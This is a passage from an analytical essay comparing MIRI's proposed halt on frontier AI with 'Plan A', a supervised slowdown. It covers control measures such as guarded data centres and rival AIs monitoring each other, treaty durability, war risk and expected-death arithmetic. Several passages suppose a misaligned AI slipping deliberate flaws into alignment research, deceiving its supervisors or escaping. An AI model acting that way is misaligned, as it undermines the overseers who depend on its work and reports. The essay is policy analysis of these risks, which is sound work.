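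AI systems could also do the research. Scher and colleagues note that this was the goal of an OpenAI team that no longer exists. The AI would have to be aligned, or its developers would have to get useful work out of it even if it were not. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely, and that it would be hard to tell if developers had achieved either. A misaligned system could produce research that looked good but contained a deliberate flaw.

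Plan A relies on the second option at first. Development would pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who also wrote parts of Plan A. These systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The planners admit that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so development would pause before reaching one.

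These precautions are much stronger than anything companies use today, and they make it more plausible that people could get safe work out of a system they do not trust. But they are better at preventing an escape than at catching bad research. A human expert might need months to find a subtle mistake in one alignment proof, and the AI could write thousands of such proofs.

### Is there a way out?

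Supporters of Plan A say that MIRI has no exit plan. MIRI's defenders answered in the same discussion that MIRI's draft creates a body that can change the rules, and that officials can approve development once somebody makes a credible case for safety. They thought it would be pointless to specify more now, because those officials will know much more about alignment by then. Plan A's supporters replied that if the body approved supervised development, the world would just be following Plan A later.

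The two proposals are less similar than that suggests, because they differ on what should happen in the meantime and how long an agreement is likely to last.

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | None above the training limit, apart from exceptions | Both countries raise a shared limit on abilities together |
| Expected length | Decades if necessary | Superintelligence around 2040 |
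| Who does the safety research | Mostly people, with existing models | Mostly AI systems at the level of the best human experts |
| How it could go badly wrong | The agreement collapses before anyone solves alignment | The AI systems deceive their supervisors or escape |

Plan A sets a short schedule because it expects an agreement to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted about two years. Plan A also estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It therefore aims to finish the work by then.

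This is a good reason not to waste the time an agreement provides, but it isn't a reason to think ten years will be enough. If alignment takes 30 years to solve, keeping to the schedule means building superintelligence with the problem unsolved. Plan A allows for this in principle, because people could keep waiting after reaching human-level systems. By then, however, each country would have far more capable AI than it has now, and if the agreement collapsed, there would be much less time before somebody built a superintelligence.

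Plan A would be easier to win support for than a full halt. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the planners expect their slowdown to bring rapid medical progress and an economy that might double in size every year. If they are right, Plan A would sacrifice far fewer benefits than a full halt. But their scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions.

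AI Futures Project does not reject a longer halt. Its scenario includes a shutdown alternative called Plan S, and one of the planners wrote that it might be better than Plan A. A commenter asked why it did not include making people more intelligent, the route that MIRI's Nate Soares favours. The planner replied that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster, and that raising the whole population's intelligence would probably take more than 30 years. The commenter still thought most enhanced people would want to stop a race to superintelligence.

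A halt could also go on too long. Bostrom imagines officials who are neither old nor ill deciding every year that it would be better to wait. Each decision might seem sensible, but together they would amount to a permanent ban. Competition normally prevents such repeated delay, and a worldwide agreement would remove that competition. MIRI's staff do not want a permanent ban either, so they have good reason to write their suggested conditions for ending the halt into the agreement.

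### Could enforcing a halt start a war?

MIRI's draft would let members attack a dangerous project as a last resort. Yudkowsky cited Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor as a precedent, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Governments have been much more careful with nuclear powers. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

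A government deciding whether to attack a superintelligence project might reason as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the attack has a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected death toll is 400 million, the same as from a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. If the project would otherwise certainly succeed, the attack saves lives on average when superintelligence has more than a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the project has only a one in ten chance of succeeding, that threshold rises to 50%.

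A government would have to guess all of these numbers, perhaps within days. If it was wrong about the project, it would risk a nuclear war for nothing. Leaders who were sure that superintelligence meant extinction, as MIRI argues in its case for enforcement, might accept an enormous risk of war on weak evidence.

Scher and colleagues decided against a harsher plan that would shut down the chips and the factories. An advantage of that plan is that it would leave years for negotiation and sanctions, which would make a war less likely.

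Racing could also cause a war. Without inspectors to check whether its fears were justified, a country might attack its rival's data centres. An agreement that the United States and China both wanted would probably reduce the risk of war between them, but forcing a halt on an unwilling nuclear power would probably increase it.

### What each side has to believe

If superintelligence would otherwise save everyone, a ten-year halt would lead to up to about 620 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by nearly eight percentage points to make up for those deaths. Someone who puts that chance at 90% would need to believe the halt would remove about a twelfth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 20% would need to believe it would remove about two-fifths. If the chance is 5%, even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

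Counting ten future people for each living one lowers the required reduction in risk to about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could then support a ten-year halt that removed a seventh of it. But they would also have to believe that the halt would not create a similar danger, such as nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship.

Opponents who think the danger is tiny can easily argue that a halt would do more harm than good. Even if Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01% were the chance of everyone dying, removing the whole risk would save 800,000 lives on average, about as many as die worldwide in five days. Counting ten future people for each living one, removing the risk would justify a delay of less than two months.

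Opponents who accept a risk of 20% have to believe that waiting ten years would not make superintelligence much safer, that safety research requires the models a halt would forbid, or that the halt would probably collapse and lead to a more dangerous race.
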